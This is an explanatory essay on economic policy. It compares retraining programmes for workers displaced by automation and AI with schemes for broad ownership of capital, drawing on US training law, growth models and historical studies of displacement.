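# Retraining Displaced Workers or Sharing Ownership of AI Gains: Two Responses to Automation

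## What retraining and shared ownership each do for a displaced worker

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines or software. It can raise total output and the income of whoever owns the machines while some workers lose their jobs. Economists and governments have proposed two kinds of remedy. Retraining teaches people who have lost a job, or may lose it, the skills for a different one. Broad ownership is any arrangement that gives most people a claim on income from capital, so that people who lose wages to automation receive part of the income it produces.

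Suppose a clerk earns $60,000 a year processing invoices. Her employer buys software that does the work and lays her off, and the best job she can then find pays $45,000. Retraining can help her only by raising the pay she can get. If it qualifies her for a job at $52,000, her yearly loss falls from $15,000 to $8,000, though she also loses any pay she gave up while studying. If nobody hires her for the new work, she gains nothing. A share in capital adds to her income without changing her wage. A $1,000 dividend would raise her income in the $45,000 job to $46,000, and she would receive the same $1,000 if she found no job or had never lost the first one.

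Economists call what happened to her displacement, which means losing a job because the work disappears or moves to a machine, not because of anything the worker did. US law uses a similar term, "dislocated worker". The Congressional Research Service's *Dislocated Worker Activities in the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA)* describes this as someone who has lost a job or had notice of losing it, has a real attachment to the workforce, and is unlikely to return to the same industry or occupation. The clerk would probably qualify. Her earnings loss is the gap between what she earns now and what she would have earned had the old job lasted. It includes the pay she lost during her months without work and any raises she missed, so it may well exceed $15,000 a year.

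Wage insurance temporarily covers part of that gap in pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A scheme that covered half would pay the clerk $7,500 a year until the benefit ended, and she would not need new skills or assets to qualify.

The case for shared ownership rests on how national income is divided between workers, who receive the labour share, and owners of capital, who receive the capital share. When an employer spends less on clerks and more on software, income tends to move from the labour share to the capital share, though some may go to lower prices or programmers' pay. Jacobs, in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, cites an estimate by the economist Loukas Karabarbounis that the US labour share fell to just under 60 percent in 2022, its lowest since the Great Depression.

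### Forms of ownership

Broad ownership usually takes one of three forms. One is a public fund, or sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns the assets and decides how to use the returns. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that Alaska's fund pays cash dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services. The clerk could not sell her share of either fund.

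A displaced worker with an individual account holds the assets in her own name. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, offer Australia's compulsory retirement accounts as perhaps the best example. But contributions to those accounts depend on wages, so they shrink when she takes a lower-paid job and stop when she has no job. Berggruen and Gardels accept that a fund for large-scale displacement would need money from a source other than people's jobs.

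Employee shares give the clerk part of the firm she works for, through a trust, stock options or a discounted purchase plan. This form of ownership ties her gain most closely to her loss. If the software saves the firm her salary, profits rise and so does the value of any shares she kept when she left. But if a rival's software drives her employer out of business, she loses both her wage and her shares.

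Proposals often describe a stake as "indexed", which can mean two things. The stake may be in an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500 list of large US firms. The holder then need not guess which of them will profit from automation. Or the stake may be a payment that a government ties to a measure of output. Trammell and Ho, for instance, treat a basic income as a given percentage of GDP, so the payment grows with the economy.

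A payment tied to output and a dividend from a share fund can grow at quite different rates. Suppose output grows by 10 percent while company profits rise from 10 to 12 percent of output. A $1,000 payment tied to output would rise to $1,100. Profits would grow by 32 percent, so a $1,000 dividend that kept pace with them would rise to $1,320. But the fund loses value whenever share prices fall, even in a year when output grows, and it misses any gains that go to private companies.

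Universal basic capital gives every person income-producing assets, while universal basic income gives them regular cash payments. Berggruen and Gardels call basic income a "redistributive handout" and say that capital lets people earn returns instead. The contrast is weaker than they make it, because a state that buys shares for people without savings must first raise the money from somebody, and they themselves suggest taxing technology firms' revenue from data.

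The schemes do differ in how much control they give citizens over the capital, and Trammell and Ho rank them on this basis. Under a basic income, people depend on the state to keep taxing and paying, whereas shareholders would have votes and receive dividends wherever the company moved. Trammell and Ho also give two reasons to discount this advantage. Rich countries already pay large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, and anyone who received cash could use it to buy shares.

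### Concentrated losses and thin stakes

A universal stake spreads its payments across everyone, so it replaces little of what a displaced worker loses unless the payments are very large. Suppose one worker in a hundred loses $15,000 a year, as the clerk does, and the other 99 lose nothing. Dividing $15,000 equally among all hundred would give each person $150, or 1 percent of the clerk's loss. To replace her full loss through a universal payment, the state would have to pay everyone $15,000, at a hundred times the cost of compensating her alone. Financing that from capital at a 4 percent return would take $375,000 of assets per person.

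If a universal payment costs as much as displaced workers lose in total, the share of each loss it replaces equals the share of workers displaced. For example, if 50 of every 100 workers lose $15,000 each, the payment is $7,500 per person, and every displaced worker recovers half. Retraining, by contrast, is better suited to an economy where few people must change jobs and plenty of decent jobs are available. It has less to offer when half the workforce is looking for work.

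A weakness of targeted help is that someone must decide who counts as displaced. The clerk has a layoff notice, but a graduate whom the firm would otherwise have hired as a clerk has also lost something and has no proof of it. A universal ownership stake goes to both.

A scheme could also give ownership specifically to displaced workers. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning imagine truck drivers receiving both transition help and shares in the autonomous trucking companies that replace them.

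### Property-owning democracy

The British economist James Meade worked out the modern economic case for broad ownership in lectures he gave in Stockholm. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, Meade (1964) started from the fact that a wage both guides how employers use labour and determines how well the worker lives. For efficiency, the wage should match what one additional worker would add to output, but average living standards depend on total output per head. Automation could raise output per head while the contribution of an additional worker rose more slowly or even fell. Efficient wages would then leave a growing share of output to the owners of property.

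Meade illustrated this effect with rough British figures. In 1959 the 5 percent of people with the highest incomes received about 66 percent of all income from property but only 17 percent of all earnings. If earnings made up 85 percent of total personal income, that group would get 24 percent of the total. If automation cut earnings to 75 percent, the group would get 29 percent, though nobody's share of the property or of the earnings had changed. He called the extreme case the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise", in which a few owners took most of the output and many workers became their servants.

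Meade thought high minimum wages would shut out workers whom employers would not hire at that wage. He preferred taxing the rich to top up low incomes, since wages could then fall to whatever level kept people in work, but the tax rates would have to be high enough to discourage work and saving. It would also leave property as concentrated as before. Meade objected to that concentration apart from its effect on incomes, because a person with property has bargaining power and "can always live for a time on his capital". With enough savings, the clerk could turn down the $45,000 job and hold out for a better one, so ownership may affect her wage after all.

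Meade therefore wanted economists to study two alternatives more closely: greater state ownership and what he called a property-owning democracy. In a property-owning democracy, every citizen would hold a moderate amount of property, pooled through insurance companies and investment trusts so that specialists chose the investments and spread the risks. An index fund does much the same job more cheaply. In *Property-Owning Democracy*, Jackson traces the egalitarian version of the idea partly to republican thinkers of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

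The American philosopher John Rawls took the term "property-owning democracy" from Meade and made the idea part of his theory of justice. Rawls objected, in passages quoted in Understanding Society's *property owning democracy* (2010), that a welfare state lets a small class keep a "near monopoly of the means of production" and so control politics indirectly. He wanted institutions to put productive means in citizens' hands "from the outset". O'Neill's *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* explains that this requires continuing limits on the concentration of ownership. A single grant of $80,000 to every young adult, which the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed, would not be enough, because ownership could concentrate again within a generation.

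Rawls wanted to spread human capital, meaning skills and education, as well as productive assets. Meade also treated education as a form of capital, and estimated that it made up 40 percent of the combined stock of physical and educational capital in the United States in 1957. On this view, retraining and share ownership both give people assets, but the assets carry different risks. A clerk cannot sell her skills or spread them across 500 employers, and the software that makes them worthless may raise the value of an index fund.

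Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, applied the argument to robots in 2015 in *Who owns the robots rules the world*, published in IZA World of Labor. He asked readers to imagine a machine that could do their job and earn their pay. If the clerk owned the software that replaced her, she would keep her $60,000 and have her days free. If somebody else owned it, the owner would collect the $60,000 while she looked for work at lower pay. Freeman concluded that workers must earn a substantial part of their income from capital, and he favoured employee ownership, partly because firms that give workers a stake perform better on average. His thought experiment is persuasive about who gains, but it assumes each worker owns the machine that replaced her. A universal fund would give the clerk a tiny part of every machine, and shares in her employer would give her a small part of one firm.

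### US training law since 1962

Retraining has a much longer record in law than shared ownership. Kremen's *MDTA* recounts that in May 1961 President Kennedy sent Congress a bill to train workers who were unemployed because of automation and technological change. Congress passed it the following March as the *Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962*. In the Act, Congress found that automation and other changes had made many people's skills obsolete, and that government must ensure "that the benefits of automation do not become burdens of widespread unemployment".

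The act offered training with a weekly allowance for up to 52 weeks, generally no higher than the state's average unemployment benefit. Before selecting a trainee, the Secretary of Labor had to determine that there was a reasonable expectation of employment in the new occupation. Apart from a small provision for young people, the allowance went only to unemployed workers who had at least three years' experience and headed a family or household. A married clerk whose husband counted as the head could therefore have taken the training but not received the allowance. By Jacobs's account, the programme trained 1.9 million people over the next decade. Men typically learned to be machinists, mechanics or welders, and women learned clerical work, which computers later began to take over.

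The focus soon moved away from automation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act and the One-Stop Delivery System* (2022) reports that most of the 1962 act's money came to serve people on low incomes and welfare. The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 gave decisions to local governments and paid for public jobs as well as courses. At their peak in 1978, there were about 755,000 of these jobs, and they took nearly 60 percent of the budget. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 ended the public jobs and required local areas to spend at least 70 percent of their funds on training low-income and dislocated workers.

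The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 opened basic services to any adult, put finding a job ahead of training, and introduced individual training accounts, which are vouchers that trainees can spend on a course of their choice. Its successor, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, is still the main federal training law. The clerk would start at one of its local job centres, where a counsellor would assess her and might approve a voucher. Jacobs estimates that the adult and dislocated-worker programmes have about 500,000 participants a year, of whom about 200,000 receive vouchers, at a cost of about $500 million. He finds little evidence that US public retraining has raised participants' earnings.

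The 2014 act's authorization ran out after fiscal 2020, and Congress kept the programmes going through annual spending bills. The House passed a renewal by 378 to 26, but it was dropped from the year-end spending package in 2024, according to *Ranking Member Scott Slams Republicans for Abandoning Bipartisan Workforce Bill Agreement*, from House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. The same committee approved another renewal bill in April 2026 on a party-line vote of 19 to 14, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP Workforce Training Bill Advances Through House Committee* (2026). In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which would create a "transition wage" for people in retraining, similar to the allowance of 1962. It would also extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according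 to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

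## What economic models predict for the two policies

How much the clerk would gain from a new skill or a share in capital depends on how machines affect pay across the economy. Economists usually study this using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when relative costs change. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) gives an example in which wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. The elasticity is two if firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, and one half if they use only 5 percent more.

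### Machines, wages and the capital share

The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function, which turns capital *K* (machines, buildings, software) and labour *L* into output *Y*:

$$Y=\left[aK^{\rho}+(1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the elasticity and *a*, which lies between zero and one, sets the weight of capital in production. The exponent ρ is negative when σ is below one and positive when σ is above one.

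Suppose firms compete, so that a machine earns what one more machine would add to output. Differentiating the function with respect to *K* gives that return:

$$R=a\left(\frac{Y}{K}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

Owners of capital receive *R* times *K* in total. Dividing that by *Y* gives the capital share, and workers get the rest. The ratio of the two shares is then

$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}}=\frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}$$

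This ratio rises with the number of machines per worker when σ is above one, and falls when σ is below one, because each machine then loses value faster than the number of machines grows.

Suppose every worker starts with $100,000 of equipment and produces $100,000 a year. The worker gets $60,000, the clerk's old salary, and the owners get the remaining $40,000. The table shows how the wage and the capital share change as equipment accumulates.

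| Equipment per worker | Wage, elasticity 0.5 | Capital share, elasticity 0.5 | Wage, elasticity 2 | Capital share, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $60,000 | 40% | $60,000 | 40% |
| $400,000 | $122,000 | 14% | $84,000 | 57% |
| $10 million | $164,000 | 0.7% | $276,000 | 87% |

More machines raise the wage in both cases. With an elasticity of one half, quadrupling the equipment doubles the wage and halves the owners' income, but output can never exceed about $167,000 per worker, because the economy runs short of people to use the machines. With an elasticity of two, output reaches $2.1 million per worker in the bottom row. The wage there has more than quadrupled, but the owners take 87 percent of the income, and their share approaches 100 percent as machines are added. A worker with no capital ends up much richer than before but far poorer than anyone who owns some.

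Adding machines leaves the wage unchanged only if machines and people are perfect substitutes, because an extra machine then makes no worker more productive. The wage can fall only if something else changes. The table holds technology fixed as machines accumulate, but the clerk lost her job because software became able to do her work. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model that kind of change in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their economy, production consists of many tasks, and the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people still do. If that fraction falls from 60 to 50 percent, the average wage falls unless output rises by at least 20 percent, because 50 percent of $120,000 is the same $60,000 as 60 percent of $100,000.

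### Why retraining needs scarce people

Retraining moves a worker from a task that machines have taken over to one that people still do. If software can also do the new job for $30,000 a year, employers have no reason to pay the worker more than that, however good the training was. If nobody can automate the new job and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, each machine installed elsewhere makes the worker's labor more valuable, because the rest of the economy depends on the work that machines can't do.

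Some work may stay scarce because customers want a person to do it. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, called such work the relational sector. He includes doctors as well as performers such as ballerinas. Software might take over a doctor's insurance forms and phone calls while patients go on paying extra to hear a diagnosis from a person. Imas and his colleagues tested the idea by asking people to bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, bidders valued a print by a person far above one by an AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply and the price of the AI print did not change. If the premium depends on a connection with a particular artist, it may not support many artists. Imas says economists lack the data to know how much people would pay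 to keep a human in most jobs.

The economist Philip Trammell, in the same interview, called the effect on the overall capital share ambiguous. If people tired of machine-made goods quickly enough to spend most of their money on each other's services, the labour share could hold up or even rise. He expects the opposite, because machines keep giving people new things to buy. He suggested that an economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that once horses, yurts and yogurt were plentiful, people would spend the rest of their money on singers, but the share of spending that goes to singers has stayed negligible. A small share need not mean low pay, though, because one percent of an economy a hundred times larger is as much money as the whole of today's economy.

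### Full automation and the reply to it

Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, examines the extreme high-elasticity case. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated capital, the return on each machine fell and each worker earned more, so the process corrected itself. Their evidence includes a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. They argue that advanced AI and robotics would end this self-correction, and that once labour no longer limits production, the share of income going to the owners of robots rises to 100 percent.

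Retraining can do almost nothing for workers in such an economy, and the distribution of income depends almost entirely on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel measure current inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and one when a single person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income Gini coefficient recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

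But Americans do not hold the same mix of assets. About a quarter have no net wealth. The poorest half keep about half of their assets in housing, and a cheap house gains little from automation. They own 1 percent of publicly traded shares. Private companies, which index funds leave out and small investors can rarely buy into, have grown from 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent.

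Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme, and they would tax large inheritances most heavily. They want to redistribute the capital itself as well as the income from it, so that ordinary people keep some control over production. Rawls gave a similar reason for preferring a property-owning democracy to a welfare state. They also warn that if assets are handed out, anyone who spent their whole stake could never earn it back from wages, so governments might have to limit how fast people may spend.

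Albrecht answered in January 2026. He finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easy and that the capital share will rise, but he denies that the share must therefore reach 100 percent. That would require either that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that capital grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if each new machine earns more than its owner's costs, no matter how many machines already exist. Those costs are the return savers demand for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent a year, and depreciation, which includes the loss of value when a better model comes out. He thinks depreciation of 30 percent a year is plausible for cutting-edge AI hardware.

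In the example with an elasticity of two, the yearly return on a dollar of equipment starts at 40 cents and falls towards 16 cents as equipment accumulates. If savers want 3 percent and depreciation takes 30 percent, they stop adding equipment when the return reaches 33 cents, at about $199,000 of equipment per worker. The wage is then $70,000 and the capital share is 48 percent. If the required return and depreciation totaled 20 percent, accumulation would stop at $3.6 million per worker and a capital share of 80 percent. It would continue forever only if they totaled less than 16 percent. Fast progress in AI encourages accumulation by making machines better substitutes for workers, but discourages it by making existing machines obsolete sooner.

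Albrecht's second objection concerns the tax. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they will invest less until the return before tax rises enough to make up for the tax. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. In the case that settled at a 48 percent capital share, if the government takes 20 percent of owners' returns after depreciation, savers need 3.75 percent before tax to keep their 3 percent. Equipment per worker shrinks to about $183,000, and the wage falls by about $1,430 a year. The tax raises about $1,370 per worker, so workers would end up slightly worse off even if the government gave them all of it.

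That result depends on savers refusing returns below 3 percent, and it takes time to appear because owners of existing equipment cannot avoid the tax. It also treats all workers alike, but an unemployed clerk has no wage to lose and would be $1,370 better off. So even on Albrecht's assumptions, a capital tax can move money from people with jobs to people without them, though it cannot make workers as a whole richer.

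On 3 January, Trammell and Patel had already added a note about a tax with fewer side effects, a flat tax on consumption paid out equally to everyone. It does not discourage saving, because people pay it whether they spend now or later. But it would not stop ownership from concentrating, which they also want to prevent. On 9 January, the day after Albrecht's reply, they defined "full automation" as a state in which machines could make every good or a close substitute for it and capital would be abundant. People might still work, and wages might even be very high. Albrecht also mentions land as a tax base that cannot move or shrink. Trammell and Patel agree that taxing land and other natural resources has this advantage, but they estimate that these resources earn about 5 percent of world income, which limits the revenue.

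In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi replies to Albrecht that it makes no sense to ask how easily capital substitutes for labour in a scenario where capital has already replaced it. He argues that such a world would be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. His larger objection is that the scenario assumes humans will still own the capital and somebody will enforce their claims. A share in a robot factory pays nothing if its owner's claim cannot be enforced.

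Zvi is right about the end state, but Albrecht was mostly writing about the decades before it, which a worker laid off now will live through. Wages may still make up half of all income in that period, so there would still be paid work to retrain for. Capital income is also growing, so a share in it is worth more every year. It is hard to fund the shares without driving away the investment that gives them value. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, in which a government decides how much to take now from something that would otherwise grow. The best tax rate in their analysis depends on how heavily people discount the future.

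### Training and cash at the same cost

Unlike these arguments, *The Macroeconomics of Automation* (Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues, 2021) includes a training programme in a model of the economy and compares it with cash payments that cost the same.

The model is a simplified US economy fitted to data for 2017. People with college degrees do managerial and professional work and own all the firms. Everyone else chooses between a routine job, such as clerical or factory work, a manual service job, and not working, depending on their ability at each kind of job. They have no savings and spend whatever they receive. Firms invest in ordinary capital and in automation equipment. The production function nests one constant-elasticity formula inside another. The elasticity of substitution between automation equipment and routine workers is about 1.9, so machines readily replace them. The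 elasticity between that combination and degree-holders is about 0.3, so cheap machines make degree-holders more valuable.

Jaimovich and colleagues first simulated a 68 percent fall in the price of automation equipment, matching the fall in information technology prices between 1989 and 2017. In the model, routine employment among people without degrees fell by 10 percent, while the actual fall among men without degrees was 17 percent. Degree-holders gained the equivalent of a 27 percent rise in consumption, and routine workers who stayed in routine jobs lost the equivalent of 9.4 percent of theirs.

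The first simulated programme gave service-work training to everyone outside the labour force who lacked a degree. It raised their ability at such work by 14.4 percent on average, a figure taken from a study of the US programme for workers who lose jobs to imports, and cost 3.4 percent of one year's GDP. The second programme spent the same sum on the equivalent of a four-year degree for more able routine workers. It cost about two years' GDP per head for each student, 29 percent of whom graduated, so it could take only one-fifteenth as many people.

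The other three experiments spread the same cost over time, as payments or tax cuts worth 0.13 percent of GDP a year. One gave everyone a basic income. This would have been roughly $80 a person in 2017, so the results are of little use for predicting the effects of payments large enough to live on. Another raised payments to people outside the labour force, and the last cut taxes on workers without degrees. In every case, a tax on degree-holders' earnings covered the cost. The table gives the percentage change in GDP and in each group's welfare, with people grouped by where they started.

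| Policy | GDP | Routine workers | Service workers | Not working | Degree-holders | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for service work | +0.72 | −0.20 | −2.29 | +0.32 | +1.09 | +0.06 |
| Degree-level training | +0.44 | +1.38 | +0.38 | +0.01 | −1.06 | +0.14 |
| Basic income | −0.24 | +0.32 | +0.30 | +0.80 | −0.50 | +0.17 |
| Payments to non-workers | −0.46 | +0.56 | +0.37 | +2.32 | −1.34 | +0.33 |
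| Lower taxes on low earners | 0.00 | +0.46 | +0.55 | 0.00 | −0.36 | +0.10 |

Training for service work raised GDP the most and average welfare the least. Only about 6 percent of the trainees ended up in work. Those who moved into service jobs gained 5.7 percent, but existing service workers lost because the newcomers competed with them. For every hundred newcomers, about seventeen existing service workers stopped working.

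The size of the pay cut depends on the production function, which gives service work an elasticity of substitution of one. Service workers therefore always receive the same share of national income. The programme increased the supply of service work by 2.9 percent and national income by 0.7 percent, so each unit of service work earned 2.2 percent less. Newcomers would lower existing carers' pay by less in a place where demand for carers was growing quickly.

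Degree-level training also crowded people out, but the losers were degree-holders, whose wages fell by 1.6 percent. Routine workers who received training gained 2.0 percent, and those who received none still gained 1.4 percent, because fewer people competed for routine jobs and having more skilled colleagues made their work more productive. Whether retraining helps low-paid workers as a group therefore depends heavily on which workers the trainees compete with.

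The cash programmes did better on average welfare and worse on output. The average gives a 1 percent gain the same weight whether the person is rich or poor, which favours payments to people who have little. Payments to non-workers also drew people out of jobs, which raised wages for routine work and led firms to buy more automation equipment.

None of the five policies gives people capital, so the basic income is only a stand-in for a shared dividend. The two would feel the same to recipients and lead about as many people to stop working. But different people would pay for them, and much of the lost output here came from taxing skilled people's earnings.

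The model also leaves out much of what makes displacement painful. Workers change jobs without searching, and in the main experiments trainees keep their new abilities permanently. The most important assumption for AI is that machines replace only routine work and make workers with degrees more valuable. The degree programme looks good because it moves people out of the work that machines replace. If software did the work of junior lawyers or programmers, people who had retrained by getting a degree might be laid off again.

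### Why competing firms may automate too much

Jaimovich and colleagues let firms automate freely in their model and study how to help displaced workers afterwards. A model from March 2026 examines whether competing firms automate more than is good even for themselves. The problem arises because laid-off workers are also customers.

Suppose ten identical firms employ clerks at $60,000 each, and software can do a clerk's work for $30,000. A firm that replaces one clerk saves $30,000. The clerk finds a job at $45,000, so her income falls by $15,000. If workers spend 80 cents of each dollar on the ten firms' products, the firms together lose $12,000 of sales. They share the market equally, so the firm that laid her off loses $1,200 and its nine rivals lose $10,800. That firm still gains $28,800, although the ten firms together gain only $18,000. Economists call the rivals' $10,800 loss an externality,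 a cost that a decision imposes on others and that the decision-maker does not pay.

In symbols, let *w* be the wage, *s* the saving on each automated job, η the fraction of the old wage that a displaced worker recovers, λ the fraction of income that workers spend in the industry, and *N* the number of firms. The industry's lost sales per automated job are

$$\ell=\lambda(1-\eta)w$$

Each firm feels only ℓ/*N* of this. Suppose also that automation gets harder as it goes on, so that converting the next job costs *k* times the fraction α already converted. A firm stops when that cost equals its own gain, whereas firms acting together would stop when it equalled their joint gain:

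$$\alpha_{\text{market}}=\frac{s-\ell/N}{k},\qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}}=\frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

With *k* at $48,000, the firms automate 60 percent of the jobs, though 37.5 percent would give them the highest profits. Compared with no automation, each firm gains $2,160 per original job, rather than the $3,375 it would gain at 37.5 percent, and workers lose $9,000 rather than $5,625. Managers may automate this much even if they all understand the result, because a firm that held back would still lose sales from its rivals' layoffs and would save nothing on its own payroll. The excess automation grows with the number of firms and would not occur with a single firm.

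Retraining raises η. If a course gets the clerk a job at $52,000 instead of $45,000, the industry's lost sales fall from $12,000 to $6,400 per job. Firms then automate slightly more, 61 percent, because they lose fewer customers. The gap between this rate and the best joint rate narrows because the joint rate rises by more, to 49 percent, now that each layoff does less harm. Wage insurance works the same way because it also replaces part of the lost pay. The gap would close completely only if displaced workers earned as much as before, and in past episodes they have usually earned less for years. If retraining led them to better pay than before, firms would automate too little.

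The model treats the clerk's new wage as fixed, which makes retraining look better than it should. In the model by Jaimovich and colleagues, newcomers lower the pay of the workers they join. Those workers would also spend less, so some of the sales that retraining had preserved would be lost after all.

Sharing profits affects layoffs through workers' spending. When workers own part of every firm, a layoff that cuts rivals' profits also cuts the dividends that workers would have spent. Some of that lost spending would have gone to the firm that made the layoff, so it lays off slightly fewer workers. If λ is the fraction of dividends that workers spend in the industry and ε the fraction of profits they receive, each firm behaves as if the market had only *N* − λε(*N* − 1) firms. With half of all profits going to workers, the ten firms act like 6.4 firms. With all profits going to workers,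 they act like 2.8. The gap still does not close, because workers spend 20 cents of every dollar outside the industry.

| Policy | Firms automate | Best joint rate | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 60.0% | 37.5% | 22.5 |
| Retraining to a $52,000 job | 61.2% | 49.2% | 12.0 |
| Workers receive half of profits | 58.6% | 37.5% | 21.1 |
| Workers receive all profits | 53.6% | 37.5% | 16.1 |
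| Tax of $10,800 per automated job | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 |

Firms would not share profits on their own. A firm that gave its workers an extra dollar would get back about 8 cents in sales, since they would spend 80 cents in the industry and the firm would receive a tenth of that. A basic income does not change the rate of automation, because everyone receives it whether or not a firm lays anybody off. A tax on profits does not change the rate either, because the plan that earns the most before a 30 percent tax also earns the most after it.

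A tax on each automated job does change how many jobs firms automate. Set at ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), here $10,800, the tax equals what each layoff costs the other firms. Firms then choose to stop at 37.5 percent. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and if that got clerks into $52,000 jobs, the right tax would fall to $5,760. In the model, only an automation tax corrects the problem fully, though retraining and profit-sharing are useful additions.

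The model measures only whether each policy corrects the rate of automation, not whether it helps the clerk. Retraining raises her income by $7,000, while the tax pays her nothing unless the government passes on the revenue. A half share of all profits might be worth a great deal to workers even though it barely affects the number of layoffs.

The totals for profits and wages also omit buyers' gains, since firms in the basic version produce as much after automating as before and sell it for less. The model covers one industry for one period, with identical firms whose owners spend nothing in that industry. Letting the owners spend their profits there narrows the gap. The model assumes that firms cannot move abroad, though a tax in one country might lead them to do so. A government would also have to count automated jobs, which is difficult when software takes over parts of many people's work.

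Setting the rate would be even harder, because the same formula gives a tax if displaced workers end up earning less and a subsidy if they end up earning more. Choi and Connell (2026) argue in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* that any fixed policy is too fragile when even the heads of AI companies disagree about whether their products will replace workers or complement them.

A central bank could also make up for the lost spending, a possibility that the automation-tax model leaves out. Fornaro and Wolf start from much the same externality, with workers who spend most of their income and capital owners who save more of theirs. In their model, automation causes a slump if policy does not respond. If the central bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, output booms, and in time workers consume more than before even though their share of income is lower. The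 bank may struggle to do this alone, because prices rise faster in the early years and interest rates may later hit zero before the economy reaches full employment. Fornaro and Wolf would therefore add employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which make workers cheaper to employ and give them more to spend.

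## What happened to workers displaced by earlier technologies

Economists have studied several waves of automation closely enough to check such models against what happened to workers. Their findings can seem contradictory because "recovery" can mean different things. An economy may regain as many jobs as it lost while the people who lost them earn less for decades, and a country may recover while the towns that lost the most work do not.

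Britain's handloom weavers, skilled workers who made cloth in small workshops, are the best-known early case. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, cite economic historians who found that factories rapidly destroyed the trade after 1815. The factories needed workers too, but for exhausting jobs that took little skill. Productivity surged, yet working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. That is longer than most working lives, so few of the weavers can have shared in the gains.

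### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, employed more people than any other US firm. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, mechanical switches and rotary dials replaced most local operators in over half the network, one city at a time.

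In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date each city's switch to dial telephone service. They compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, which the comparison accounts for, but the timing also depended partly on regional managers' decisions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

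When a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. AT&T hired mostly young, white, American-born women, and this group lost nearly 2 percent of its jobs. Because turnover was high, automation may have closed off a first job to as many as 10 to 15 percent of the most affected age groups.

Yet the next generation of young women was as likely to have jobs as the one before. Some became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and others took lower-paid work serving food. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed such workers before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers once they were available. But in manufacturing cities, and where the Great Depression had left demand weak, the loss of operator jobs seems to have outweighed the new work.

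New work kept pace with automation in the wider US economy too, but only until the late 1980s. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and a co-author estimated that automation displaced 17 percent of jobs between 1947 and 1987 in the industries that adopted it, and that a similar number of comparable openings replaced them (as reported by the World Economic Forum, 2020). After 1987, there were fewer new openings than displaced jobs.

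Even when enough new work appears, it often goes to people other than the displaced workers. Autor and Thompson point out that US statistical agencies did not list web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018, and that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers.

### What displaced workers lost

Women who were already telephone operators when their city switched to dial service did worse than the women who came after them. Many married and changed their names, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find them in the next census. They matched each operator with a similar working woman from the same neighbourhood and compared how the two were doing ten years later.

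Telephone operators in cities that switched to dial service were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators than those in cities that had not. Among those over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job, the switch put about 7 in every 100 out of work. The women still working had moved towards occupations that paid about 5 percent less. A government survey at the time traced 78 displaced operators in two cities and found that 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and had taken lower wages.

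*What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses Dutch records to follow workers year by year at about 35,600 firms from 2000 to 2016. The firms reported what they paid outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts and warehouse systems. This spending came in bursts, so Bessen and colleagues counted a firm as automating in any year when the share of its costs spent on automation was at least three times the usual level. About 29 percent of firms had at least one such year.

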